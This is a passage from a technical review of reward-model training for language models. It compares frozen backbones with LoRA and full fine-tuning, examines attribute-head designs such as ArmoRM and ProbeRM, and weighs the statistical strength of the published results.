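| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | LoRA | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |

On the in-distribution test, the LoRA model's lead grew from 3.9 points to 4.9 and then to 8.3 as the training set grew. Going from 40,000 to 400,000 pairs raised the LoRA model's accuracy by 3.3 points, while the frozen model's fell by 0.1. With 8,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, so the frozen model's drop is within sampling error, but the 8.3-point gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

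The frozen head's plateau looks real, at least for the final hidden state of this backbone, and not a result of too little training. Yang and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.00001 for all their reward models, which is normal for fine-tuning but about a hundred times lower than many researchers use for probes. But they also trained for two passes over the data in each case, so the head took ten times as many steps with 400,000 pairs as with 40,000. It didn't improve with those extra steps, as an undertrained head should have.

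The frozen reward model in *OR Else* reached 60–61% accuracy on its own training pairs, but this is weaker evidence that frozen features impose a low ceiling. A head with a million weights should be able to memorize most of the 8,000 pairs, even if the labels were random. Three passes over the data were probably too few, so the accuracy reveals little about the features.

How to interpret the plateau also depends on whether Yang and colleagues used a linear or a nonlinear head. Their list of baselines says the frozen model's head was nonlinear, but an appendix says all the baseline models used a linear one. If the head was nonlinear, the problem in the toy example can't fully explain the plateau, because such a head could have combined features like a and b itself. In that case, either the final state lacked some relevant information or the information was too tangled for a small network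 to extract.

Conventional reward models can gain even more from a tenfold increase in data. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* compares models trained on a tenth of a dataset with models trained on all of it:

| Dataset | 10% of the data | All the data |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 69.5% | 76.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| OpenRLHF mixture | 77.9% | 85.6% |
| Argilla | 82.5% | 92.3% |

The gains run from 6.7 to 9.8 points. Both versions trained for two passes over their data, so the full-data models also took ten times as many steps, and some of the gain may come from longer training. The results show that ordinary reward models are often far from a plateau when their developers run out of data. The experiment included no frozen models, so it can't show a gap between frozen and fine-tuned ones.

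### Whether freezing wins when data is scarce

The frozen model clearly leads in the table only on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 training pairs, where it scored 68.8% and the LoRA model scored 65.1%. Yang and colleagues conclude from this run that fine-tuning does worse than freezing out-of-distribution when data is limited. They attribute this to the randomly initialized head, which damages pretrained features during fine-tuning. Their own method tries to prevent that damage by also training the network to generate text. But only the HHH-Alignment result supports their conclusion. On MT-Bench, the other out-of-distribution test in that run, the two models nearly tied, at 67.6% and 67.7%.

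HHH-Alignment is also very small. It has 221 comparisons: 59 on helpfulness, 61 on honesty, 58 on harmlessness and 43 in a mixed category. The reported score is the average of the four accuracies. For a model that is right about 67% of the time, the standard error of that average is

¼ √(0.67 × 0.33 × (1/59 + 1/61 + 1/58 + 1/43)) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points. If the two models made independent errors, the difference between them would have a standard error of √2 × 3.2, or about 4.5 points, which is larger than the 3.7-point gap itself.

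That calculation slightly overstates the uncertainty, because both models judge the same comparisons and will tend to fail on the same hard ones. The standard error of the difference therefore depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on 20% of the comparisons, the standard error is about 3 points. The gap, which amounts to about eight comparisons, would reach two standard errors only if that happened on fewer than about 8% of them, which seems unlikely for models trained so differently.

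The same calculation also weakens a result that favors fine-tuning. With 400,000 training pairs, the LoRA model led by 7.0 points on HHH-Alignment, which is only about 1.6 standard errors if the errors are independent. This experiment therefore provides very strong evidence for fine-tuning in-distribution but fairly weak evidence elsewhere.

Freezing the language model may still work better when data is scarcer or noisier. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, small networks trained on stored embeddings matched or beat a LoRA model when labels were few or often wrong. With 8,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, however, the LoRA model was already 3.9 points ahead on new pairs from the same source.

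### Full fine-tuning on the same pairs

A comparison from October 2026 fills one hole in the earlier experiment, because it trains every weight of the language backbone instead of using LoRA. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, the researchers took a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters and 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a public dataset in which AI feedback determines the preferred response to a question about an image. They trained a linear head on the frozen model and, separately, fine-tuned the model on the same pairs. (The part that processes images stayed frozen in both cases.)

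| Test | Frozen, linear head | Full fine-tuning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out RLAIF-V pairs | 55.1% | 63.7% | 8.6 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, overall | 57.7% | 68.6% | 10.9 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, five core categories | 54.4% | 61.3% | 6.9 |
| VL-RewardBench, without pairs seen in training | 67.2% | 72.7% | 5.5 |

The third row is a fairer comparison than the second because it leaves out a safety category in which some heads' scores mostly reflected response length. Fine-tuning still won every test by more than five points. The frozen head was barely above chance on held-out pairs from the training source. Each figure comes from a single run, but Multimodal RewardBench has 4,711 test pairs, so sampling error there is small.

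Frozen heads nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model when trained on different data. The researchers trained heads on 15,000 pairs that a program had made from image captions, for instance by changing "red fence" to "blue fence" in the rejected version. One such head scored 68.2% overall on Multimodal RewardBench, about the same as the model they had fully fine-tuned on RLAIF-V, and 58.4% on the five core categories, 2.9 points below that model. Although the caption pairs contained more than twice as much text as the RLAIF-V data, the result suggests that the need for fine-tuning depends on the comparisons as well as on the backbone. An altered caption usually differs from the original in one fact that a vision-language model already represents, whereas two real answers differ in many ways at once, and a linear head must learn from a noisy label which of those differences mattered.

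Fine-tuning was also more accurate in an older comparison on models from the GPT-4 family. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied how well a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Their main experiments used fine-tuning, but in an appendix they froze both models and trained only linear classification heads, for up to 200 passes, on correct labels and on the weaker model's labels. The trends across model sizes were similar for both methods.

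The appendix plots the results without listing the values, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. It covers only some of the paper's 22 language classification tasks and leaves out the ChatGPT preference data from the main experiments. Burns and colleagues found probes useful mainly because they were quick to train, and several ideas that first worked on probes later worked with fine-tuning too. But some losses that reward confident predictions helped in early probing experiments and then did less well than the paper's main method with fine-tuning.

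### Between a frozen backbone and full fine-tuning

The results on gemma-2B-it apply to full fine-tuning only as far as LoRA approximates it. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, compared the two methods when training a reward model for their own language model. They trained one version with a linear head and LoRA matrices of rank 128. For the other, they trained the head alone first and then the entire network, because starting with an untrained head made the network worse early in training. They saw no significant difference and kept LoRA, which needs less memory.

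They give no accuracies for that comparison, so it is hard to know how small a difference they could have detected. A more basic fault is that their reward model favored longer summaries. On responses from the language model they wanted to improve, it agreed with people on 71.7% of pairs where people preferred the longer summary, but on only 33.7% where people preferred the shorter one. Two training methods could easily tie if both mostly teach the reward model to reward length.

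Burns and colleagues tried the same two techniques, LoRA and training the head first, on their own problem, and neither improved on ordinary fine-tuning. However, they initialized their heads with weights copied from the language model's output layer instead of random weights, which may have made a separate first stage unnecessary.

LoRA trails full fine-tuning slightly in more careful measurements on other tasks. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares the two methods for classifying unsafe prompts, reviews this work. According to the review, Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that researchers who had reported a tie had selected and evaluated their models on the same data and had rarely tested for significance. With separate data for selection and evaluation and 10 to 20 random seeds, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training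 examples. On Llama-2-7B, LoRA with ranks of 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning, and a rank of 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for further pretraining.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that LoRA recovered a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and 99% for Llama-3.1-8B, while training 3% to 13% as many parameters. The improvement is in predicting example answers, not in ranking responses.

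If reward models behave similarly, full fine-tuning would have widened the gaps on gemma-2B-it by perhaps a point or two. The learning rate could matter as much. The same paper recommends 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, and Yang and colleagues trained their LoRA models at a hundredth of the recommended LoRA rate. Their validation loss had leveled off by the second pass, so the models were not obviously undertrained, but a better rate might have raised their accuracy further, which would also favor fine-tuning.

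Another compromise is to freeze the lower layers and train the upper ones. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) did this with ModernBERT, a small network pretrained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Pan built separate reward models for chat, reasoning and safety in two sizes, and used an automatic search to set the learning rate and the number of frozen layers.

| Backbone | Layers | Frozen for chat | Frozen for reasoning | Frozen for safety |
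|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, 400M parameters | 28 | 26 | 12 | 7 |
| ModernBERT-base, 150M parameters | 22 | 2 | 17 | 12 |

For chat, the search froze nearly all the layers in the larger network and almost none in the smaller one. Either the number of frozen layers mattered little, or the search was too noisy to find the best number. On RewardBench, the larger models scored 78.8% on chat, 91.2% on reasoning and 89.3% on safety. A reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 89.7%, 90.6% and 92.8%, respectively.

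These are impressive scores for such small networks, but they are weak evidence about the effect of freezing weights. Pan did not test each technique separately. Her models also receive both responses at once and fill in which is better, while an ordinary reward model scores each response alone. She tried the usual design too, a classification head on the hidden states, but it did worse than the fill-in format. For reasoning, the best runs used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, and they beat full-rank fine-tuning, so training more weights evidently doesn't always help.

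The chat result fits the case for changing the features. The larger ModernBERT network scored lowest on chat, and one pass of ordinary training on conversations raised that score from 78.8% to 83.9%. ModernBERT had not had the conversational training that most open chat models receive, so its pretrained features were probably one reason for the lower chat score.

### Whether the gap shrinks with larger backbones

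Larger models might need less fine-tuning. They have wider hidden states, and predicting text better should require them to represent more of what distinguishes a good answer. Reward heads on frozen models do improve as the model grows. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* trained heads on caption pairs, and their VL-RewardBench scores rose from 66.9% with a 2-billion-parameter backbone to 72.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

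Fine-tuned models improve with size too, however, so the gap need not close. The fully fine-tuned models that Yao and colleagues trained gained about six points on rm-static between 70 million and 1 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also trained a LoRA reward model on Mistral-7B, whose RewardBench average can be set beside that of gemma-2B-it:

| LoRA reward model | 40,000 pairs | 400,000 pairs |
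|---|---|---|
| gemma-2B-it | 64.5% | 68.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 68.2% | 76.3% |

The larger model gained 8.1 points from the extra data and the smaller one 3.7. The two models come from different developers, so size may not be the only cause. But if larger backbones gain more from additional comparisons, the gap between full fine-tuning and a frozen readout that has already plateaued could widen as models grow. The experiment did not include a frozen Mistral-7B to test this.

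The vision-language study compares frozen heads with full fine-tuning at several model sizes. On Multimodal RewardBench, the frozen head was ahead with the smaller backbones, and full fine-tuning caught up only at 8 billion parameters and above, which is the opposite of what one would expect if large models made fine-tuning unnecessary. On VL-RewardBench, the frozen head still led at 32 billion, although the researchers had stopped that fine-tuning run at step 150 of a planned 400. The size comparison appears to use the caption pairs, which suit frozen heads unusually well. On the RLAIF-V pairs, where fine-tuning clearly won, the study reports full fine-tuning only at 2 billion parameters.

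For text, the closest evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues found that reward training before freezing added 1.3 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.1 points at 8 billion, a small gain that did not shrink with size. None of these studies compares frozen and fully fine-tuned text backbones at several sizes on the same human preferences, so there is little evidence so far that scale will make fine-tuning unnecessary.

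## The case for fine-tuning first, then freezing and adding attribute heads

A conventional reward model returns a single number, even when it is well fine-tuned, so a low score doesn't show whether an answer was wrong, rude or badly organized. Developers could get separate scores by fine-tuning one network for each quality, but they would have to train every network and run them all on every response. It takes less compute to fine-tune the backbone once on ordinary comparisons, freeze it, and fit a small attribute head for each quality.

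Fine-tuning the backbone first gives it the training that seems to matter for accuracy, and freezing it afterwards keeps the later steps small. Ratings of named qualities are scarcer than plain comparisons, which is a reason to estimate few weights from them. Heads on a frozen backbone also share no weights that are still being trained, so adding a new head can't change the others. In a network trained on all the ratings at once, the attributes share weights, so training on one can interfere with another.

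The risk of fine-tuning on comparisons first is that the backbone mainly learns whatever decides those comparisons. If annotators rarely care how technical an answer is, nothing in the Bradley–Terry loss preserves that information in the last hidden state. Pretraining may have put it there, and fine-tuning may leave it intact, but neither is guaranteed.

### How ArmoRM works

The best-known model of this kind is ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). Wang and colleagues froze the backbone of a Llama 3 8B reward model, which an earlier project had trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, and put 19 linear heads on top. Four of the paper's five authors had worked on that earlier project.

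The heads learn from ratings instead of comparisons. Many preference datasets begin as ratings that their makers convert into pairs. This loses information, because a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. ArmoRM's heads use the original ratings from eight datasets, about 585,000 examples, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The attributes include helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, safety and code readability. Some are near-duplicates. Helpfulness, for example, appears twice because about 200 American annotators rated it in one dataset and GPT-4 rated it in another, under different instructions.

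Each head minimizes the squared error between its prediction and the rating. If H is a table with one row per rated response, holding its hidden state, and r is the list of ratings for one attribute, the best weights are

w = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀr

provided there are enough varied examples for the inverse to exist. This is ordinary linear regression, so it needs no gradient descent and no random starting point. Each head also uses only the responses that have a rating for its attribute, so gaps in the merged data do no harm. Wang and colleagues stored the hidden states and solved for the heads on a CPU. The 19 heads have about 78,000 weights between them.

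Most of the 19 scores turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity, so adding them up would favor long answers. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbose

Wang and colleagues chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with the verbosity score on one reference dataset, UltraFeedback. Suppose λ for helpfulness is 0.6. An answer with helpfulness 0.80 and verbosity 0.90 then scores 0.80 − 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.26, while an answer with helpfulness 0.70 and verbosity 0.50 scores 0.70 − 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.40, so the second answer now ranks higher. The correction works on average over UltraFeedback, but scores could still correlate with length on other kinds of prompts. It also relies on the verbosity head's estimate of how wordy an answer is.

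A gate then decides how much each attribute counts. It reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the response begins, and outputs 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

R = Σ gᵢ(x) rᵢ′

where gᵢ(x) is the gate's weight for attribute i on prompt x. A question about algebra should get little weight on safety, and a question about explosives should get a lot. Wang and colleagues trained the gate with the Bradley–Terry loss on roughly a million comparisons from ten datasets, keeping both the backbone and the heads frozen.

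For any single prompt, ArmoRM is still a linear head, with weights Σ gᵢ(x)(wᵢ − λᵢ w_verbose). But the gate changes these weights from prompt to prompt, so it can give more weight to a helpfulness head when a request is harmless and to a safety head when it is harmful. ArmoRM can therefore reward compliance in the first case and refusal in the second, which a plain linear head may be unable to do.

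The gate also makes the model harder to interpret. It is a neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 6.3 million parameters, roughly 80 times as many as the heads have. A developer can look up the 19 scores and 19 weights behind any judgment, but not see why the gate produced those weights.

### What ArmoRM's gain can and cannot show

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the reward model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6. ArmoRM has 8 billion parameters, and in 2024 its score was within 0.3 points of that of a reward model with 340 billion.

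| RewardBench category | Reward model that supplied the backbone | ArmoRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 | −2.5 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 | +11.7 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 | +4.4 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 | +10.9 |
| Prior sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 | −0.6 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 | +5.4 |

Wang and colleagues froze ArmoRM's backbone after it had been through full reward training. Their result shows that a reward-trained backbone contained useful information that its original head did not use, or at least that further training on top of it can help. It is not evidence that a frozen pretrained backbone is good enough.

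The source of the 5.4-point gain is unclear. ArmoRM simultaneously added 19 sets of ratings, a correction for verbosity, a nonlinear gate and a large set of comparisons to train that gate, and Wang and colleagues report no version with only some of these. The comparisons include 80,000 about steps in mathematical solutions and 50,000 about code, and RewardBench's reasoning category tests mathematics and code, so part of that large gain may come from relevant data. Fitting one new linear head to the same comparisons would have been an easy check, as would averaging the 19 corrected scores without a gate.

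Later experiments give a rough idea of what a gate adds by itself. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, put a gate and several linear heads on frozen reward-trained backbones and compared them with a single linear head trained on the same comparisons, without attribute ratings. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama backbone, the gated version was 2.2 points more accurate on SHP and 1.3 points more accurate on a general mixture of preference data. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone, it was 0.5 points more accurate on that mixture but 3.5 points less accurate on comparisons from LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots. These gains are all well below ArmoRM's 5.4 points. The tests differ, so this is only suggestive, but it seems more likely than not that most of ArmoRM's gain came from the new data.

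### ProbeRM and its missing control

ProbeRM, from November 2026, follows the same order of training but has no gate. Wang and colleagues adapted Qwen3 with LoRA on 95,017 comparisons, froze it, and then fitted five heads, for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to the context. The final score is the average of the five, so each head contributes a fifth of its own score, and readers can see how the total was reached without examining a second network.

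All five heads learn from a single rubric, which avoids ArmoRM's mixture of rating schemes. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol proposed grading criteria for 70 human comparisons. A smaller model tested each proposal by trying to pick the preferred response with it, and GPT-6.1-Sol condensed the ones that worked into 25 criteria, five for each head. Then GPT-6.1-Sol and a second teacher model, DeepSeek-4.1-flash, each gave 18,800 responses a whole-number score from 1 to 5 on every quality. The heads learn to predict the average of the two scores. Each head computes

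s = 1 + 4σ(w · z + b)

where z is the hidden-state vector after rescaling and b is a constant. The sigmoid σ keeps the score between 1 and 5. When w · z + b is zero, the score is 3.

At 8 billion parameters, each head has 49,152 inputs but only 18,800 training responses, so it could almost certainly fit any set of scores perfectly, even random ones. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues stop training each head when its error on 600 held-out pairs stops falling. Heads that use only the last layer scored 0.84 points lower at 4 billion parameters and 0.18 points lower at 8 billion, so the inputs from the other layers add little.

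That small loss fits the idea that Bradley–Terry training gathers preference information in the final hidden state. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to several layers of two reward models and found that the top layer worked best. By contrast, in the frozen vision-language models of *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, which had no reward training, the last layer was never the best.

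ProbeRM's ablations are more informative than ArmoRM's single comparison. The figures are means over four benchmarks:

| Version | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method: LoRA training, then five heads | 66.02% | 68.06% |
| LoRA training, then one head for the average teacher score | 65.85% | 66.98% |
| Five heads on the unadapted pretrained backbone | 64.68% | 66.00% |
| LoRA reward model alone | 61.25% | 62.46% |

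Heads on the unadapted backbone beat the LoRA reward model by about 3.5 points at both sizes. The two were trained on different labels, so this gap doesn't by itself show that freezing a pretrained model works better than fine-tuning it. The LoRA model was trained on 95,017 comparisons, each recording only which response won. The heads were trained on 94,000 scores (18,800 responses rated on five qualities) from language models much stronger than Qwen3. The number of labels is almost the same, but a graded score from a strong model probably carries far more information than one noisy choice between two answers.

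The comparison lacks a control, which would be a Qwen3 backbone fine-tuned on those same teacher scores. If this control scored well above 68%, freezing would be reducing ProbeRM's accuracy, and the results in the table would mostly reflect better labels. If it only matched ProbeRM, the case for fine-tuning once and then freezing would be strong, because keeping the backbone fixed would not reduce accuracy. Neither ProbeRM's ablations nor ArmoRM's results are enough to determine which is true.

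The single-head version helps separate the value of the labels from the value of having several heads. At 4 billion parameters, the full method beats the LoRA model by 4.8 points, and one head trained on the average teacher score accounts for 4.6 of them. At 8 billion, it accounts for 4.5 of 5.6. Splitting the score into five attributes therefore adds 0.2 points at the smaller size and 1.1 at the larger. Even if this gain is noise, making the scores readable did not reduce accuracy here.

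The smaller gaps could be noise. One of the four benchmarks has only 620 pairs and another has 1,000. Each mean has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, although comparisons between versions are somewhat more precise because every version judges the same examples. The 3.5-point gap between the unadapted heads and the LoRA model is probably real. The benefit of reward training before freezing (1.3 and 2.1 points) is less certain, although it is positive at both sizes.

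Wang and colleagues also ran ArmoRM on the four benchmarks: RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and a set of 1,000 comparisons from educational applications, judged by teachers. JudgeBench tests whether a model can pick the correct one of two answers to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Teachers' choices | Mean |
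|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B (2024) | 65.4% | 53.4% | 67.6% | 53.6% | 60.0% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 8B (2024) | 71.5% | 60.8% | 70.0% | 56.5% | 64.7% |
| ProbeRM, 8B (2026) | 69.5% | 65.3% | 73.0% | 64.4% | 68.1% |

ArmoRM does worse on other tests than its 89.0 on the original RewardBench suggests. Its JudgeBench accuracy is within two standard errors of chance. Skywork-Reward, a conventional single-score reward model from the same year, beats it on every test and also beats ProbeRM on RewardBench 2. The comparison leaves out the reward model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone, so it doesn't show whether ArmoRM's 5.4-point gain over that model would carry over to these tests.

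### Training the backbone on the attributes as well

An alternative is to train the whole network on the attribute ratings. Researchers at NVIDIA did this with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their follow-up paper, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), adds comparisons of the same responses, with three grades of strength from "slightly better" to "much better". Because the ratings and comparisons cover the same prompts and responses, they allow an unusually fair test of one against the other.

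They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with a linear head in each of these ways:

| Training of the backbone and head together | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry loss, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then the weighted Bradley–Terry loss | 93.7 |

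The weighted loss multiplies the usual loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, from 1 when the preferred answer is slightly better to 3 when it is much better. With that information included, comparisons did about as well as ratings. The standard error of a score near 93 on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs is about half a point, so the differences between 92.4, 92.7 and 93.0 mean little. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than using all the information the annotators provided. For ArmoRM, this suggests that switching from comparisons to regression did not by itself produce the gain.

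Predicting five attributes instead of one lowered the score by at most 0.6 points. Wang and colleagues mention possible conflicts between attributes as a drawback of the five-attribute model. Freezing the backbone prevents such conflicts, but allowing them seems to do little harm at this size.

The best result came from regression first and Bradley–Terry training second, the reverse of ArmoRM's order. Both stages trained the backbone, so the experiment does not show what would have been lost by freezing it. A direct test would be to fit the five attribute heads to the frozen 93.7 model and compare their predictions with those of the model trained on all five attributes.

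Regression scores are also easier to interpret. A rating model's outputs mostly stay between 0 and 4, and a 4 means "perfectly helpful", as it did for the annotators, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed scale and are only useful for comparing answers to the same prompt. The best version of the NVIDIA model, which reached 94.1 by extrapolating slightly beyond the weights that had reached 93.7, gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.65.

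### Whether an attribute head measures what its label says

Readable scores are useful only if their labels are correct. A head labeled "accuracy" learns whatever pattern in the hidden states predicts accuracy ratings. If accurate answers in the training data also tend to be well written, the head will partly measure good writing.

Wang and colleagues tested this for ProbeRM by damaging good responses on purpose. They took 200 responses, had DeepSeek-4.1-flash worsen each one in five separate ways, and had people check that each edit mainly harmed the intended quality. Then they measured how far each head's score fell, on the scale from 1 to 5:

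| Quality damaged | Accuracy head | Compliance head | Clarity head | Coverage head | Fidelity head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Compliance | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Coverage | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Fidelity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Each kind of damage lowered the matching head's score the most, which is why Wang and colleagues call the scores "causally faithful". The matching head's score fell 1.4 to 2 times as far as the other four did on average.

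The comparison down each column is less favorable, because all five heads reacted most strongly to damaged clarity and only the clarity head should have. The accuracy head's score, for example, fell by 0.15 when the facts became worse and by 0.63 when the writing became less clear. The edits were not equally severe. The clarity edits may have ruined the responses while the accuracy edits changed one detail, so the columns don't prove that the accuracy head is more sensitive to style than to facts. But a developer can't conclude from a low accuracy score that the answer contains an error. The heads seem to share a large component, something like general quality, with a smaller component specific to each attribute.

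Some of the overlap could come from the teacher models rather than the backbone. Language models that grade five qualities at once may mark an unclear answer down on all five, and a head that copies their grades accurately will do the same. When Wang and colleagues removed what each quality had in common with the other four, what remained of each head's predictions still correlated with what remained of its teacher scores at 0.59 to 0.79, so the heads track what is distinctive in the grades for each quality. The educational benchmark can't show whether those grades separate the qualities as people would, because the human teachers there chose only an overall winner.

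ArmoRM has a form of the same problem. Its heads for helpfulness, correctness and other attributes correlated so strongly with verbosity that their scores needed a correction before their sum was usable.

Huo and colleagues approached the question from the side of the backbone. Their benchmark, MRMBench, freezes a reward model, discards its head, and trains a new linear classifier for each of six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the easier version, the classifier only has to say which of two classes a response belongs to, such as harmful or harmless. ArmoRM averaged 76.6%, the reward model that supplied its backbone 76.4%, and the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct 71.8%. (The paper calls such chat models baselines and contradicts itself about whether they had any training on preference data.)

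ArmoRM and its parent should get the same results, since they have the same frozen backbone and the test replaces the heads. They match exactly on harmlessness, correctness and coherence but differ by 1.5 points on helpfulness, which gives a rough idea of how much these figures vary even when the backbone is the same.

There is a more serious difficulty. Two unrelated reward models, one based on Gemma-2B and one on a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, have nearly identical scores on all six qualities:

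| Quality | Gemma-2B reward model | OpenLLaMA-3B reward model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5% | 54.5% | 83.2% |
| Helpfulness | 71.7% | 71.7% | 67.5% |
| Correctness | 74.5% | 74.5% | 69.8% |
| Coherence | 72.5% | 72.7% | 68.8% |
| Complexity | 90.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 82.2% | 79.3% |

Two different networks would be unlikely to agree this closely unless their classifiers had learned almost nothing and were giving nearly every response the most common label. The class sizes and the training both fit this explanation. For complexity, 87% of the training examples carry the same label. Huo and colleagues trained each classifier for one pass over 10,000 to 15,000 examples in batches of 128, or about 100 steps, at a learning rate of at most 0.00005, which is very little training for a linear probe.

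If this reading is right, constant guessing scores about 74.4% on average, and the reward-trained backbone behind ArmoRM is only two points better. On five of the six qualities, ArmoRM does slightly worse than constant guessing. Its hidden states may still contain the information, since a classifier can rank responses well but set its threshold in the wrong place. Accuracy on this benchmark can't show that they do. The exception is harmlessness, where constant guessing would score about 54.5%, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 77.1%, and ArmoRM and its parent both scored 83.2%. Reward training therefore does seem to have made harmfulness easier to read from the hidden states.

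MRMBench may be a better guide to how useful a reward model is for training than to what its representations mean. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, used each one to train a language model, and found that MRMBench accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how often the resulting language model beat a reference. The correlation was 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. But the ten reward models came from two backbones and five amounts of training data, so any test whose scores rise with the amount of data would have correlated well.

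Even an accurate probe would show only that a hidden state contains information about a quality, not that the reward depends on it. Suppose a state has one entry for correctness and one for length, and the original reward head puts all its weight on length. A probe could read correctness from the state even though correctness has no effect on the reward. ArmoRM and ProbeRM avoid this problem because they calculate their final scores explicitly from the attribute scores. The attribute scores therefore explain the final score, but the quality of that explanation still depends on how accurately each head's label describes what the head measures.

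### Heads that find their own specialties

Attribute ratings are expensive, and a reward model trained on them can score only the qualities chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues asked whether several heads on one reward-trained backbone would specialize in sensible ways without any ratings. The heads, which they call "experts", are linear. A gate weights the experts based on the prompt, and the gate and experts learn only from comparisons.

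With the usual training, the experts did not specialize. On SHP, where the prompts come from known categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction), the gate spread its weight almost evenly over five experts. The experts' judgments had a correlation of 0.59 with each other. Of the 50 prompts for which the gate gave an expert the most weight, on average only 60.8% came from that expert's main category.

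Wang and colleagues then added three terms to the loss. The first pushes the gate to rely on few experts for each prompt. The second pushes it to use all the experts about equally over a batch, so that no single expert dominates. The third penalizes experts whose score differences correlate across pairs. The correlation between experts fell to 0.01, the share of prompts from the main category rose to 84.8%, and each expert became 5.6 points more accurate in its own category than the average expert. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%, about the level of a single linear head (70.7%). On the general mixture of preference data, accuracy fell by only about one point.

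These experts are labeled differently from ArmoRM's heads. A language model writes each expert's description after seeing the prompts that activate the expert. The description, something like "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", identifies the prompts the expert handles but not the qualities it rewards in an answer. A developer can learn from it that a mathematics expert scored a response, but not whether the response lost points for a wrong result or for untidy working.

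Separate experts can also make a reward model easier to adapt to someone's tastes. Wang and colleagues froze the experts and retrained only the gate, using 50 examples of a preference such as humor or scientific rigor. Averaged over seven preferences, accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1% with specialized experts and by 9.6 points to 53.5% with ordinary ones. ArmoRM's accuracy rose by 0.6 points to 42.9%. Its 19 heads may give scores that are too similar for new weights to change the ranking, which would fit their strong correlation with verbosity, or the method of adjusting the gate may work poorly for ArmoRM.

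The specialized experts had a much smaller advantage over ordinary ones when the initial comparisons came from LMArena, reaching 79.2% compared with 78.7%. A simple reweighted ensemble of 20 reward models reached 80.0%. The degree of specialization also depends on tuning. In single runs on SHP, doubling only the weight on equal use of the experts cut the share of prompts from an expert's main category from 85.6% to 67.2%.

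## Whether pretraining supplies the signal: tests with randomly initialized networks

Every text reward model compared so far starts from a pretrained network, so their accuracies don't show how much pretraining contributed. Yang and colleagues' frozen model levelled off at about 64%, and ProbeRM's heads averaged 66% on an 8-billion-parameter backbone that had no reward training. Both figures are above chance, but some of that margin may come from information that even an untrained network would pass on, such as which words a response contains.

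Starting the same network from random weights would separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture and preference data. If the random network were as accurate as the pretrained one, pretraining would have contributed nothing to preference accuracy. If the pretrained network scored 72% and the random one 58%, the architecture and preference data would account for 8 of the 22 points above chance (50%), and pretraining for the other 14.

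Nobody appears to have published this control for a text reward model at modern scale. The indirect evidence suggests that pretraining supplies most of the signal, but it is too weak to estimate the share.

### Three experiments with different purposes

| Experiment | What trains on comparisons | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
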